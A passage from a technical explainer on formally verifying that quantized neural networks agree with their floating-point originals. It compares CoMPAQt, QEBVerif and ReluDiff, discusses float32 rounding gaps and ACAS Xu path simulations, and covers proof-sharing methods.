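At 8 bits, the MNIST networks nearly always agree with the original, but the system can rarely guarantee it, so starting at 8 bits takes more computation for them than starting at a higher precision. If the work per multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, the fully connected MNIST network requires as much multiplication work as a 14.6-bit network when the system starts at 8 bits, and as much as a 13.3-bit network when it starts at 12. Averaged over all the networks, starting at 8 bits still cuts the multiplication work to less than a quarter of the original's. These figures are calculated from bit widths, not from measured time or energy, and the device has to store every version of the network, including the original.

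A second design avoids storing the original network by using several low-precision networks trained from different random starting points. It guarantees only that the returned class matches the output of the floating-point version of whichever network produced it, which may not be the network the developer wanted to preserve.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also simulated 10,000 aircraft encounters with small networks trained on the ACAS Xu task. With the 8-bit networks, the aircraft's path differed from the original network's by an average of 72,104 feet, more than 13 miles. With the 16-bit networks, the average was still 4,669 feet. One different decision changes the aircraft's position and therefore every later input, so a high rate of agreement on separate test inputs is poor evidence that the paths will match. The corrected system followed the original's path in every simulation.

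### The rounding that remains

| Method | Arithmetic assumed for the original | Arithmetic assumed for the quantized network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluDiff | Real numbers | Real numbers, with 16-bit weights |
| QEBVerif | Real numbers | Integer activations, with rounding and clamping |
| CoMPAQt | Real numbers | Rounded and clamped activations, but real-number sums and biases |

The "floating-point network" in CoMPAQt is the real-number model, so the guarantee can fail for the float32 program at inputs where the original network's margin is almost zero.

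A bound E on the float32 deviation of the margin, such as Murray's, could close this gap. CoMPAQt's search requires the original's margin for c to be at most 0. Relaxing this to at most E would include every input at which the float32 program might disagree. In the earlier worked example, E was 0.0047 for inputs of length up to 10. An image with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 can have length 28, which would raise E to about 0.013. CoMPAQt's average d for the fully connected MNIST network is 0.16 at 12 bits and 0.012 at 16 bits. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that float32 rounding may not be negligible at 16 bits.

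The quantized side of CoMPAQt has a smaller gap. The experiments add in float32, and an error there can push a sum across a rounding boundary and change the activation by a whole step. But the simplified encoding already allows half a step on either side of the exact sum, so the machine's value can fall outside that range only by the tiny float32 error.

QEBVerif's model is the closest to an integer device, provided the device rounds to the nearest value. A device that rounds down can be off by almost a full step, about twice the error that the difference rule allows for.

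### Agreement or direct verification

For a single property in one region, verifying the quantized network directly is probably better if the network is small enough. The integer program contains one network instead of two, and the answer doesn't depend on how closely the networks match. A quantized network can be robust even where its scores are far from the original's, and a difference bound can't prove robustness there.

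A difference bound is more attractive when the original network already has many proofs, since one bound extends to the quantized network every property that holds by a large enough margin in the region the bound covers. It may also be the only option for larger networks. QEBVerif's interval stage handled a network of 4,890 neurons in about five minutes, more than twice the size of the largest network in the exact experiments, although it proved fewer than a fifth of the bounds at 8 bits. If the requirement is that the quantized network behave like the original, agreement may be the only property to verify.

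When verifying several quantized versions of a network, one can also try to reuse parts of a proof. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the idea for a single network. A verifier first proves that every point in a set of hidden-layer values leads to the right class, and stores that set as a template. For a new input region, it calculates as far as that layer, and if the result lies inside the template, the proof is finished. In the paper's experiments, up to 95% of proofs matched a template.

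Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen write that Ugare and colleagues (2022) transfer proofs between similar networks, which speeds up robustness verification for different quantization schemes. This verifies each quantized network but doesn't prove that it agrees with the original. Quantization also changes the layers after a stored template, so the template can be reused only if it is shown to be valid for the new layers. The result covers rounding and clamping only if the underlying verifier accounts for them.

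More recent work on single networks suggests that the savings can be modest. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) found that careless reuse can even slow verification. On one MNIST network, an existing strategy matched 57.8% of proofs and made DeepZ 1.28 times as fast. Choosing templates based on measurements of the workload raised the match rate to 85.2%, but increased the speedup to only 1.41 times.
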